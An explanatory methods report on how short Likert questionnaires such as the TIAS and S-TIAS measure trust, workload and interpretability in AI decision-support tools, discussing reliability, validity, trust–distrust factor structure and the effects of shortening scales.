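# Measuring trust, accountability and interpretability in AI decision-support tools with short Likert questionnaires

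## What are these short questionnaires, and what are they meant to show?

An AI decision-support tool gives a person a prediction, a recommendation or an explanation, and the person then makes the decision. For example, a radiologist might read a scan on which software has already marked a suspected lesion, or a recruiter might see a computed score beside each application. Researchers who test these tools usually want to know whether users trust the tool, feel they understand it and find the work hard, as well as whether their decisions improve. Less often, they ask whether users still expect to answer for the outcome. They usually measure these perceptions with a short questionnaire. Participants try the tool and rate a few statements or questions, mostly on five- or seven-point scales, and the researchers report the averages as trust, interpretability, workload or accountability.

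Many of the questions are based on three older questionnaires. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from 1988, uses six questions to rate the workload of a task. The System Usability Scale (SUS), from 1996, has ten items and gives a score from 0 to 100. The third is a 12-item trust questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has several names, and this report uses TIAS. All three are older than the AI systems researchers now apply them to.

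In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) drew on all three in one survey. NeuroViz is a web page that animates the training of a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights. It is closer to a teaching aid than a decision-support tool, but the survey is typical of the field, and one of its trust items was about decision support. Thirty-one graduate students in computer science and data science tried NeuroViz and six established visualisation tools for five to seven minutes each, then filled in an online form. For every tool they gave ten SUS ratings, four workload ratings, one rating of how much they had accomplished and five trust ratings. Each student therefore gave 140 ratings, in addition to answering some extra statements, a ranking exercise and open questions.

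| Quality | What the students rated | Scoring | Mean for NeuroViz | What the authors concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | The ten SUS statements | 0 to 100 | 80.97 | Usability in the "excellent" range |
| Workload | Mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration | Mean of four ratings, 1 to 5, lower is better | 1.68 | The display reduces cognitive effort without losing depth |
| Trust | Reliance on the outputs, trust for decision support, predictability, confidence in accuracy, transparency | Mean of five ratings, 1 to 5 | 4.20 | Showing the training step by step adds to users' confidence |

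NeuroViz had the best mean of the seven tools on all three measures. On trust, only its lead over Netron, a static viewer that doesn't show training, was statistically significant. On workload, none of the six comparisons met the paper's significance threshold, but the authors had corrected for multiple comparisons twice. Five would have met it with the usual single correction.

The students also ranked five of the tools by how trustworthy their explanations were. NeuroViz came third, behind TensorFlow Playground and CNN Explainer, although its five-item trust score was higher than theirs. Small differences in wording and form between the two questions were enough to change the order.

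### From a quality nobody can see to a claim about a tool

Trust and workload are constructs, which are qualities that nobody can observe directly. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire as a series of items, each a single question or statement, that together measure one construct. Researchers first define the construct. Research on trust in AI most often uses a definition that Lee and See wrote for automation in 2004, which describes trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve the person's goals in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers then write statements that a trusting user would tend to accept and a wary one to reject, such as "I can rely on this tool's outputs".

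A Likert item is a statement of this kind with an ordered set of answers, usually five or seven, running from disagreement to agreement. Researchers also use the name loosely for similar ratings, including questions about how demanding a task was. Strictly, the numbers attached to the answers only give their order, since the step from 3 to 4 need not represent the same change in attitude as the step from 4 to 5. Sharma and Rawassizadeh therefore compared the tools using tests based on ranks, though they also reported means, as nearly everyone does.

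The answers to several items then become one composite score, in most cases their plain mean. With k items and answers x₁ to xₖ,

composite score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / k

Two users of a tool could get the same score on the five NeuroViz trust items while holding different views of it. If one answers 5 to the first four items and 1 to the item on transparency, the score is 21/5 = 4.2. If the other answers 4 to the first four and 5 on transparency, the score is also 4.2. The first user would act on the tool's output without understanding how it works, while the second finds the tool clear and is mildly positive about the rest. The composite score doesn't distinguish between them, which is reasonable only if the five items are interchangeable signs of one attitude.

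The researcher then averages the composite scores across all participants, compares the average with that of another tool or another version of the same tool, and attributes the difference to some feature of the design. A conclusion like "step-by-step animation increases trust" depends on every earlier step, and careful statistics in the final comparison cannot correct an error made before it.

### Reliability and validity

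Some of the variation in any set of scores is random error. For example, a participant may misread a statement, or hesitate between 3 and 4 and pick one. Reliability is the share of the variation, measured as variance, that is not random error. At a reliability of 0.80, random error accounts for a fifth of the variance in people's scores.

Researchers mostly estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with the correlations among them. In its standardised form, where r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items,

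α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ten questionnaire items, five on trust and five on distrust, with 385 people in the UK. The items were selected from 60 candidates generated by the language model GPT-4.1. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. The participant then saw advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in the questionnaires. The five trust items had an average correlation of 0.75, so α = 3.75/4 ≈ 0.94, which matches the reported value. Two items with the same average correlation would give an α of only 0.86.

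A high alpha means that answers to the items correlate with one another, but it doesn't show what the items measure. Five paraphrases of one sentence would also produce a high alpha. Kopka and colleagues themselves interpret their high correlations as a sign that the scale measures something narrow.

A score is valid to the degree that evidence supports reading it as a measure of the intended construct, such as trust. There are several kinds of evidence, and the health-advice scale provides an example of each.

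- **Content validity** concerns whether the items cover the construct and leave out what does not belong to it. Ten experts rated 28 candidate statements about AI health advice for relevance, and the authors kept the ten that scored best.
- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related construct. People who scored high on trust in the AI's health advice also tended to score high on the TIAS, with a correlation of 0.67.
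- **Discriminant validity**, which some authors call divergent validity, is evidence that measures of supposedly different constructs do not measure the same thing. Trust in the advice was uncorrelated (0.00) with how much effort people said the task had cost them.
- **Criterion validity** is a relation to an outcome that the score ought to predict. Among the 146 participants whose first choice differed from the AI's, trust correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's recommendation.

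Kopka and colleagues left the NASA-TLX question on frustration out of their discriminant test because they expected frustration to be related to trust. The NeuroViz survey includes frustration, which makes up a quarter of its workload score. If a tool scores well on both workload and trust, part of the agreement may therefore come from the overlap between frustration and trust.

Combining items into a composite assumes that they belong together. Factor analysis checks this by testing how few underlying dimensions, or factors, are enough to explain the correlations between all pairs of items. Suppose ten items fall into two groups of five, with strong correlations within each group and weaker ones between the groups. Explaining that pattern takes two factors, so a single average over all ten items would mix two different things. The analysis also gives each item a loading, which measures how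 closely the item follows its factor. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers let the grouping emerge from the data; in confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the grouping beforehand and check how well it fits. For the health-advice scale, a model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better than a one-factor model, and all loadings were between 0.80 and 0.90. The two factors were still strongly correlated, at −0.84. Researchers have to name the factors themselves, based on their judgement of how the items are worded.

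Evidence of this kind needs many participants. Kopka and colleagues cite a common recommendation of at least 300 for a confirmatory factor analysis, about ten times the size of the NeuroViz sample. A typical tool evaluation is too small to validate its own questionnaire, so it has to rely on other studies that tested the original items in their original wording.

### Why so few questions

Measurement theory favours more items. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed only studies with more than one trust item, arguing that several items even out random error and better capture a construct with many sides. The reasons for using fewer items are practical.

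These questionnaires are short partly so that they can be repeated. Trust changes as a tool succeeds and fails, and a single questionnaire at the end of a session misses those changes. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed 83 papers and found that 13 of the 55 studies with questionnaires gave them after every trial, in practice after every decision, and six more gave them after each block of trials. If people answered after each of 30 decisions, a 12-item scale would require 360 ratings and a three-item scale 90. For this reason, researchers typically keep the TIAS for the end of a block or of the whole task, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of 30 ways to measure trust. In *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, professionals who assess autism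 watched a series of videos. After each one, they judged the risk, rated their confidence in that judgement and answered one seven-point question about their trust in the AI's decision for that case.

Researchers also shorten questionnaires when they need to measure many things in one survey. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), which compares tools that help people check AI answers, used a single survey after the task to measure workload, trust in the answers, trust in the supporting information, and how useful and easy to use that information was. It measured both kinds of trust with the S-TIAS, a three-item short form of the TIAS. It also cut the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire to four questions "for brevity", dropping two that the researchers considered irrelevant to the task. Unlike the NeuroViz study, it kept the question on performance and dropped the one on time pressure.

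Short questionnaires also save participants' time, which matters most when they are professionals with other work waiting. Such participants can still complete longer sets of questions. The clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics who tested a risk-prediction tool for *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) answered the NASA-TLX, the SUS and the TIAS in full, a total of 28 items. But trust is often a secondary outcome in applied studies, and Kopka and colleagues observe that researchers then tend to write a single question of their own. Kopka and colleagues offer their four-item short form as a replacement for that question.

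### Asking people instead of watching them

Most research on trust in AI measures it with questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues quote an estimate of 89% of publications, from *Trust in Human-AI Interaction* by Ueno, Sawa and colleagues (2022). Vereschak and colleagues surveyed 83 papers, of which 66 measured trust quantitatively. Of those 66, 56 used questionnaires and 25 recorded behaviour, with some doing both. Of the 56 papers that used questionnaires, 24 relied on a single question.

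The share is lower in medicine, though still a clear majority. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust explicitly. Of those 57, 41 (72%) used self-report and 17 (30%) used observed behaviour, such as overriding the AI. The reviews' percentages have different denominators and their definitions of self-report differ, so the figures do not establish a trend. However, *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of three decades of research, describes behavioural measures as becoming more common in medical AI while questionnaires remain dominant.

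The main argument for asking people about trust, rather than observing their behaviour, is that trust is usually defined as an attitude. Acting on a system's advice is reliance, a behaviour that eventually helps or harms a patient but can have several causes. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that a busy operator may accept a recommendation for lack of time to check it, and that people fall back on their own judgement when the stakes are high. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) decided against using acceptance rate, the share of AI-generated code that a programmer keeps, partly for this reason and partly because many programmers prefer to request code in a chat window, where it is harder to say what counts as accepting a suggestion.

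Behaviour can also be uninformative. In the health-advice study, 239 of the 385 participants had already chosen what the AI later recommended, so their final choice could not show whether the advice had influenced them, but they could all still say how much they trusted it. Some constructs involve hardly any observable behaviour. Perceived interpretability is a user's own report of how well they understand a system. Felt accountability is the expectation of having to answer to someone for a decision, and a doctor who approves an AI recommendation leaves the same log entry whether or not they have that expectation.

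## Where do the trust questions come from, and what do they capture?

Most trust items go back to two theories. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published the older one in 1995 to explain trust between people in organisations. They defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something important for them, whether or not the person can monitor or control that party. In this theory, the willingness depends on believing that the other party has the necessary skills (ability), keeps to acceptable principles (integrity) and has motives in line with one's own (benevolence).

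In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See matched these beliefs to three kinds of information about a machine. Performance corresponds to ability and covers what the automation does and how reliably. Process corresponds to integrity and covers how the automation works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose corresponds to benevolence and covers why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended. A radiologist might trust lesion-marking software because it has rarely missed a lesion (performance), because she knows which features of the image it uses (process), or because she believes the manufacturer built it to find cancers early (purpose).

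Items from existing questionnaires fit these categories fairly well. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue for research on human–robot interaction, lists the full TIAS under *Trust in Automation*. In the TIAS, "The system is dependable" is about performance, "The system has integrity" is about process, and "The system is deceptive" is about purpose, with agreement counting against the system. The database also lists a 2019 questionnaire by Moritz Körber under *Trust in Automation (TiA)*. In Körber's questionnaire, "The system works reliably" is about performance, "I was able to understand why things happened" is about process, and "The developers take my well-being seriously" is about purpose. But the boundaries between the categories are loose. Lee and See count predictability as performance in their main discussion and as process in their summary of earlier research.

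Some items fit none of the three categories. "I can trust the system" concerns trust itself, which Lee and See distinguish from the beliefs behind it. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude, while Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is an intention. Körber's definition combines the two, describing trust as a user's attitude "to be willing to be vulnerable" to the system's actions.

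Many researchers use neither definition. According to the *Supplementary Materials for “How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?”*, which accompany the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, Lee and See's definition appeared in nine papers (11.25%) and Mayer and colleagues' in five (6.25%). Researchers can therefore report "trust" in two studies but mean different constructs, even before they choose the questionnaire items.

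### How Jian and colleagues built the TIAS

The most widely used trust questionnaire was built from the words people connect with trust, rather than from either theory. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (1998), Jian, Bisantz and colleagues objected that earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory of trust. The report, written for the US Air Force and followed by a journal article in 2000, describes three studies.

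1. **Collecting words.** The researchers took 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was related to trust, and also described trust and distrust in writing, which yielded 38 more words. The researchers dropped unrelated and ambiguous words and kept 96.
2. **Rating the words.** A group of 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust, on a seven-point scale. Some had trust between people in mind, some trust in automated systems, and some trust in general. The researchers kept 30 words, half of them strongly related to trust and half strongly opposed to it.
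3. **Comparing pairs.** Thirty other students rated the similarity of every pair of these words, such as "love" and "sneaky". With 30 words there are 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs.

Jian and colleagues then ran a cluster analysis on the similarity ratings. This method starts with each word on its own and repeatedly merges the most similar words or groups to build a tree. The researchers cut the tree into clusters at a level of similarity that gave roughly as many groups as an earlier factor analysis had suggested, and wrote 12 statements based on the clusters.

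Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The five distrust items come first: the system is deceptive; it behaves in an underhanded manner; I am suspicious of its intent, action or outputs; I am wary of it; and its actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome. The seven trust items follow: I am confident in the system; it provides security; it has integrity; it is dependable; it is reliable; I can trust it; and I am familiar with it.

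This method explains some of the odder items, such as the one about whether software has integrity. The word "integrity" came up because it is close to "honour" and "loyalty" in ordinary English. The students in the first study judged "familiarity" unrelated to trust, and the researchers kept it only because earlier questionnaires had used it. In the second study, however, it was among the five words most related to trust in automated systems.

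The TIAS became a standard before there was much evidence for it. None of the three studies that produced it asked anyone to rate an actual system. The expert review in the HRI Scale Database points out that the original article doesn't define trust, doesn't explain how the words became statements, and reports no test of the questionnaire's reliability or validity. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the finished statements.

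### One score or two

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the more closely people rated a word as related to trust, the less others rated it as related to distrust, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96. These correlations are across words, using average ratings, and different people rated the words for trust and for distrust. They show that English speakers treat "deception" and "honesty" as opposites in meaning, but testing whether one user can trust and distrust the same system at once requires correlations across people.

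Researchers have since scored the TIAS in two ways. Some reverse the distrust answers, so that an answer x becomes 8 − x, and average all 12 items. Others calculate one mean for trust and another for distrust. The difference matters most for people whose views are mixed or unformed. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes good poems but is bad at providing scientific literature. Suppose that a user who has seen both answers 6 to every item, while a newcomer with no reason to trust or distrust it answers 2 to every item. Their single scores are

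experienced user: (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.33

newcomer: (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 = 3.67

Both scores are close to the midpoint of 4, so the two people look almost equally lukewarm. When trust and distrust are scored separately, the first person scores 6 on both and the second scores 2 on both.

Scharowski and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment with 1,485 US residents to find out which scoring method the answers support. Each person watched two of four short videos, one of a car and one of a chatbot, and one of the two systems was trustworthy while the other was not. The trustworthy car drove safely through a city, while the untrustworthy one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The trustworthy chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example saying that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the untrustworthy one made errors such as calling 50 bigger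 than 5,000. Participants filled in the TIAS after each video, with "AI" in place of "system", which gave 2,970 completed questionnaires.

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis to compare a one-factor model with a two-factor model that separates trust and distrust. The models differ only in how they treat the correlation between trust and distrust, which the two-factor model estimates from the data and the one-factor model in effect fixes at −1.

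| Measure of fit | One factor | Two factors | Criterion for good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² (degrees of freedom) | 2857.47 (54) | 1256.79 (53) | Lower is better |
| RMSEA | 0.157 | 0.103 | Below 0.06 |
| SRMR | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or lower |
| CFI | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or higher |

All four measures concern the gap between the relations among items that a model predicts and those in the data. The χ² statistic measures that gap but grows with the sample. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) adjusts for sample size and for the degrees of freedom, df, which are the number of ways in which the data could contradict the model. Its basic formula, with N as the number of questionnaires, is

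RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

For the 2,970 questionnaires, this gives 0.132 for one factor and 0.087 for two. The published values are higher, probably because they include a correction for answers that aren't normally distributed. The SRMR summarises the correlations the model leaves unexplained, and the CFI compares the model with one in which all items are unrelated.

The one-factor model fails every criterion. The two-factor model fits clearly better, but its CFI only just passes and its RMSEA is well above the usual cutoff. Scharowski and colleagues based their recommendation on the improvement and on the other two measures. They compared only these two models, so another structure might fit better. The remaining misfit may arise because near-synonyms, such as "dependable" and "reliable", correlate more strongly than a shared factor would predict.

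"Confident", "dependable", "reliable" and "can trust" all have loadings of about 0.95 on the trust factor. "Familiar" has a loading of only 0.49, so the factor explains about a quarter of the variance in answers to that item (0.49² = 0.24). Someone can be familiar with a system and distrust it because of what they know about it.

In other respects the questionnaire did well. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for the trust items and 0.88 for the distrust items. Mean trust was 4.57 for the accurate chatbot and 2.00 for the inaccurate one. For the safe and unsafe cars, it was 4.10 and 2.06. These differences are large, but the videos were also extreme. The study shows that the TIAS can distinguish a chatbot that fails at basic arithmetic from one that doesn't, but it is weaker evidence that the TIAS can detect the difference between two versions of a competent tool, which is what most evaluations need.

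### Two constructs, or two kinds of wording?

Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, and argue that the two may be distinct constructs. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust and distrust as different ways of handling uncertainty. A trusting person disregards possible bad outcomes and takes the risk, while a distrustful person focuses on those outcomes and takes precautions. On this view, distrust is more than a lack of trust, because a newcomer can lack trust without taking any precautions.

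The correlation between the two scores supports this to some extent. Across the questionnaires it was −0.70, and random error in the answers can't account for the whole gap between that and −1. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two alphas corrects for such error:

−0.70 / √(0.94 × 0.88) ≈ −0.77

Much of this correlation also comes from the videos, since the ones showing bad AI lowered trust and raised distrust in nearly everyone. The quality of the AI explained 45% of the variance in trust and 41% of the variance in distrust. Among people who watched AI of the same quality, the correlation was roughly −0.47. Trust and distrust were also related differently to emotion. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust.

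Every trust item in the TIAS is favourable to the system and every distrust item is unfavourable, so a split between trust and distrust is also a split between positive and negative wording. Wording alone can produce two factors. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises their scores on both sets of items and weakens the negative correlation between the sets. Others miss the change of direction after the fifth item. Researchers have found such factors in questionnaires on usability and on the look of websites, where nobody thinks the positive and negative items measure different things. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge wording as an alternative explanation, but argue that, unlike in those other cases, there is a theory behind the distinction between trust and distrust.

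I don't find the emotion results decisive either way.

A tendency to agree with statements would produce the same asymmetry, since it strengthens correlations between scales scored in the same direction and weakens those between scales scored in opposite directions. The experiment gave no sign that trust and distrust are separate constructs. The inaccurate chatbot scored 2.57 points lower on trust and 2.50 points higher on distrust than the accurate one. For the cars, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05 points. In both cases, the two differences were nearly equal and opposite, but each video showed an AI that was either wholly good or wholly bad, so participants had little reason to feel both trust and distrust.

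Two earlier studies that Scharowski and colleagues cite, one on automation and one on AI, also found two factors in the TIAS. They don't show whether content or wording causes the split, because the same items would produce it either way. A better test would vary wording and content independently, with items such as "The system is unreliable" and "The system is honest". If "unreliable" grouped with "reliable", content would explain the split, and if it grouped with "deceptive", wording would be the likelier cause. Another test would be to find a feature of a tool that changes distrust but not trust.

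The case for reporting two scores is stronger than the case that they measure two constructs. Separate scores are useful under either explanation, and readers can combine them but can't recover them from a single average.

### A bias towards positive answers

Wording may also affect how high the scores are. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the TIAS is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered, so the bias could affect many published results.

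This could happen partly because the questionnaire has seven trust items and only five distrust items, so a habit of agreeing doesn't cancel out in the single score. Once the distrust items are reverse-scored, someone who answers 7 to everything gets (7 × 7 + 5 × 1) / 12 = 4.5, which is above the midpoint even though the answers contradict one another. The fixed order could matter too, because respondents consider deception and harm before they reach the favourable statements, and an ordinary tool may look good by comparison. Randomising the order would spread such effects across the items.

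A mean of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that users trust a tool. Comparisons between two tools are safer if participants rate both on the same form, because a constant bias cancels out. The bias can still hide a difference if it pushes scores so close to the top of the scale that a better tool has no room to score higher.

### What the other scales contain

Researchers often choose one of three sets of questions as an alternative to the TIAS. These sets differ in content more than one would expect from their shared label.

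The psychologist Bonnie Muir developed the oldest set of trust questions in the 1980s and 1990s for operators of automated processes. She drew on research about couples, which describes trust as growing from predictability to dependability and then to faith. Researchers usually adapt the wording to their own system. For example, in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) used five questions about a "robot teammate", including how far its behaviour "can be predicted from moment to moment" and how much the person trusted it overall.

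Only two of Körber's 19 items, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", are about trust in the system itself. The others cover the system's competence, how understandable it is, its developers, and the user's experience with similar systems and view of automation in general. A single average over all 19 would mix a judgement about one tool with the user's background, so someone who has never used a similar system would score lower for that reason alone.

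In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues compiled eight trust items for AI systems that explain their outputs. They took most of them from a 2009 study of cruise control and added one from each of three other questionnaires, including "I am wary of the [tool]" from the TIAS. They left out the TIAS items on integrity because it was unclear what integrity means for a machine, and those on familiarity because experimenters already know how much experience their participants have. They also thought the first four TIAS items all measured the same thing.

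| Topic | TIAS (12 items) | Muir, as adapted by Guo and colleagues (5) | Körber (19) | Hoffman and colleagues (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the system works | Dependable, reliable | Functions properly, can be counted on | Six items on competence and errors | Reliable, gives right answers, fast, better than a novice |
| Whether it is predictable or understandable | None | Predictable, consistent | Four items | Predictable |
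| Honesty and intentions | Deceptive, underhanded, has integrity | None | Two items on the developers | None |
| Trust, confidence or wariness itself | Confident, can trust, wary, suspicious | Overall trust | Trust, can rely | Confident, wary |
| Other | Security, harm, familiarity | None | Experience with similar systems (two), automation in general (three) | Liking |

The same tool could therefore score well on one scale and badly on another. Suppose a hospital's software is accurate, but staff suspect the vendor designed it to promote its own products. That suspicion would lower the software's scores on the TIAS and Körber's questionnaire. Hoffman and colleagues' scale has no item on motives, so the suspicion could affect the score only indirectly, for example through the item on wariness.

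Some of Hoffman and colleagues' items also combine two claims. In one, users rate their agreement that the tool is highly reliable and that they can "count on it to be correct all the time". A user who knows that a tool is right in 95% of cases could agree with the first claim but not the second, so no single rating would be correct. The item becomes harder to answer as users better understand the tool's limits.

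There was little evidence for the scale when it came out. Hoffman and colleagues argued that it must be reliable because its items overlap with those of older scales, including the TIAS, which they said researchers had shown to be highly reliable. But the reliability figures in Jian and colleagues' report are for word-similarity ratings, not questionnaire answers. Those ratings became stable after eight or nine raters. Reliability also depends on the items and the people answering them, so an old scale's reliability doesn't establish that a new one is reliable. Körber did test his questionnaire, but according to the review in the HRI Scale Database, he added two items after the analysis, and the final items don't capture trust as he defined it.

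### Trust or perceived trustworthiness

That last criticism applies well beyond Körber's questionnaire. Only nine of the 44 items in the four scales are directly about trust, confidence or wariness. Most of the others are about qualities of the system or its makers. Nadine Schlicker and colleagues distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from its perceived trustworthiness, which is a user's assessment of it. This distinction leads to the objection that most "trust" scales measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. In an earlier draft of their paper, Scharowski and colleagues made the milder point that some questionnaires measure a system's capability or benevolence "rather than trust itself".

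Both theories support the objection. For Mayer and colleagues, ability, integrity and benevolence are reasons for trust, and trust is the willingness to be vulnerable that may result. For Lee and See, beliefs about performance, process and purpose come before the attitude of trust. A doctor may judge a diagnostic tool to be reliable and still not want to depend on it for a patient with an unusual history. If she agrees that "The system is reliable", we learn her belief about the tool but not her attitude towards depending on it.

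The setting of a study matters as much as the items. Under Lee and See's definition, trust arises only where a person is uncertain and has something to lose. The participants in Scharowski and colleagues' experiment watched recordings and had nothing at stake. They rated the risk in the accurate chatbot's video at 8 out of 100. They could judge whether the chatbot seemed trustworthy, but they probably could not trust it in Lee and See's sense. The same is true of many evaluations in which participants make decisions about fictional patients or loan applicants.

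In the same experiment, "I can trust the AI" had almost exactly the same loading as the items on dependability and reliability, so respondents hardly separated the belief that the AI is reliable from the attitude of trusting it. This is a fair defense of the scales for that experiment, but the items would also correlate strongly if the belief caused the attitude. The videos showed little except how well each AI performed, so viewers had few other grounds for trusting it. The belief and the attitude would be more likely to diverge among professionals who are accountable for the outcome and know of risks that the tool's accuracy doesn't cover.

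A second defence is that beliefs are reasonable evidence of an attitude, since Lee and See describe an attitude as an evaluation of beliefs. People also find it easier to say whether a tool is reliable than to report a willingness to be vulnerable. For a designer, perceived trustworthiness may be more useful to measure than trust, because a clearer display or a better explanation works by changing what users believe about the tool. These arguments justify including the items, but they don't justify calling the score "trust". If most items concern reliability and competence, "perceived reliability" is a more accurate name for their average, and researchers who want to measure trust can separately report the items that mention it.

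Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, but a questionnaire measures only how much users trust the tool. A mean score of 6 would suggest well-calibrated trust in a tool that is nearly always right, but too much trust in one that is often wrong. Interpreting the score therefore requires a separate measurement of the tool's accuracy.

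## Can three or four questions replace a full trust scale?

Shortening a questionnaire normally makes its scores less reliable, because random errors cancel out less in an average of three answers than in an average of 12. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published a formula for this loss in 1910. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, write it as

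ρₙ = n·ρ₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the reliability of the existing questionnaire, n is the new number of items divided by the old number, and ρₙ is the predicted reliability of the new version. Cutting a 12-item scale to three items makes n = 3/12 = 0.25. If the long scale has a reliability of 0.95, the prediction for the short one is

(0.25 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.2375 / 0.2875 ≈ 0.83

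Random error would then make up 17% of the variance in scores instead of 5%.

The formula for standardised alpha, α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄), has the same structure, with the number of items k in place of n and their average correlation r̄ in place of ρ₁. Solving it for r̄ gives the average correlation behind a published alpha:

r̄ = α / (k − (k − 1)·α)

If a 12-item scale has an alpha of 0.95, the average correlation between its items (r̄) is about 0.61. Three items with that average correlation have an alpha of 0.83, the same as the Spearman–Brown prediction.

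Textbooks usually derive the Spearman–Brown formula for parallel items, which all measure the same thing equally well. Few real questionnaires meet that condition. Ellis and Sijtsma proved that if items are drawn at random from a large pool, even one that covers several dimensions, reliability still approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the test gets longer. In their simulations of short tests that mix dimensions, however, the formula could overstate the benefit of adding items. Researchers who build a short form also keep the items with the best statistics rather than drawing them at random. Therefore, 0.83 is a benchmark for the effect of length alone, and a large departure from it reflects which items the researchers kept.

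### How McGrath and colleagues built the S-TIAS

McGrath and colleagues (2025) introduced the three-item S-TIAS in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. They wanted a form short enough to use repeatedly during a task. Following earlier advice, they took items from an existing scale instead of writing new ones. They began by testing the full TIAS.

The researchers recruited 270 US residents online for each of Studies 1 and 2. Each participant read a short story about using one AI application and imagined being the user. In Study 1, the application was a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a mobile phone plan or a medical diagnosis app, and it had performed either well or badly. In the bad version of the phone story, the assistant's top-ranked plan had poor reception and too little data, and the user was stuck with it for six months. Study 2 varied the application's integrity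 instead of its performance and replaced the medical app with a flight-booking app. The dishonest phone assistant put sponsored plans first without telling the user. Participants then answered the TIAS, which the researchers scored as a single average, and rated three statements about whether they would follow the system's recommendations.

Mean trust was higher for the good version in all six comparisons, by 1.60 to 2.26 points on the seven-point scale. TIAS scores also rose with people's general tendency to trust machines, most clearly among those who had read a good version. The scores were mostly unrelated to people's tendency to trust other humans.

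To choose items for the short form, McGrath and colleagues calculated four statistics for each of the 12:

- its correlation with the total score on the other 11 items;
- the alpha of the scale without it;
- the average correlation among the remaining items without it;
- its correlation with the intention to follow the system's recommendations.

Three items most often ranked near the top: "I can trust the AI assistant", "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable". The first correlated with the rest of the scale at 0.84 to 0.91 across applications and studies, while the item on familiarity correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39. The item on dependability did about as well as the one on reliability (0.75 to 0.90, against 0.76 to 0.88), so the choice between them was nearly arbitrary.

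Studies 3 and 4 tested the result on 182 and 180 new participants, using only the phone-plan assistant. Study 3 varied the assistant's performance, and Study 4 varied its integrity. In each study, about half the participants answered the TIAS and the other half the S-TIAS.

| Study and form | Mean trust, bad assistant | Mean trust, good assistant | Cohen's d | β for intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
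| Study 3 (performance), TIAS | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Study 3 (performance), S-TIAS | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| Study 4 (integrity), TIAS | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Study 4 (integrity), S-TIAS | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 | 0.92 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By this measure, the three items separated the good assistant from the bad one at least as well as all 12 did. But in Study 3, the bad assistant scored 3.45 on the TIAS and 2.66 on the S-TIAS, so an S-TIAS mean from a new study is not comparable with a published TIAS mean. One likely reason for the gap is that people can call an assistant unreliable without calling it deceptive or harmful. They then give mild answers to the distrust items, and after reverse scoring, these answers keep the TIAS average up.

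The last column shows how well trust predicted intentions. A β of 0.75 means that when trust is one standard deviation higher, the predicted intention is 0.75 standard deviations higher. The regressions controlled for age, education, gender, both general tendencies to trust and the version of the story. The TIAS had the larger β in Study 3 and the S-TIAS in Study 4. Each regression included fewer than 90 people, so the results give no good reason to prefer either form as a predictor.

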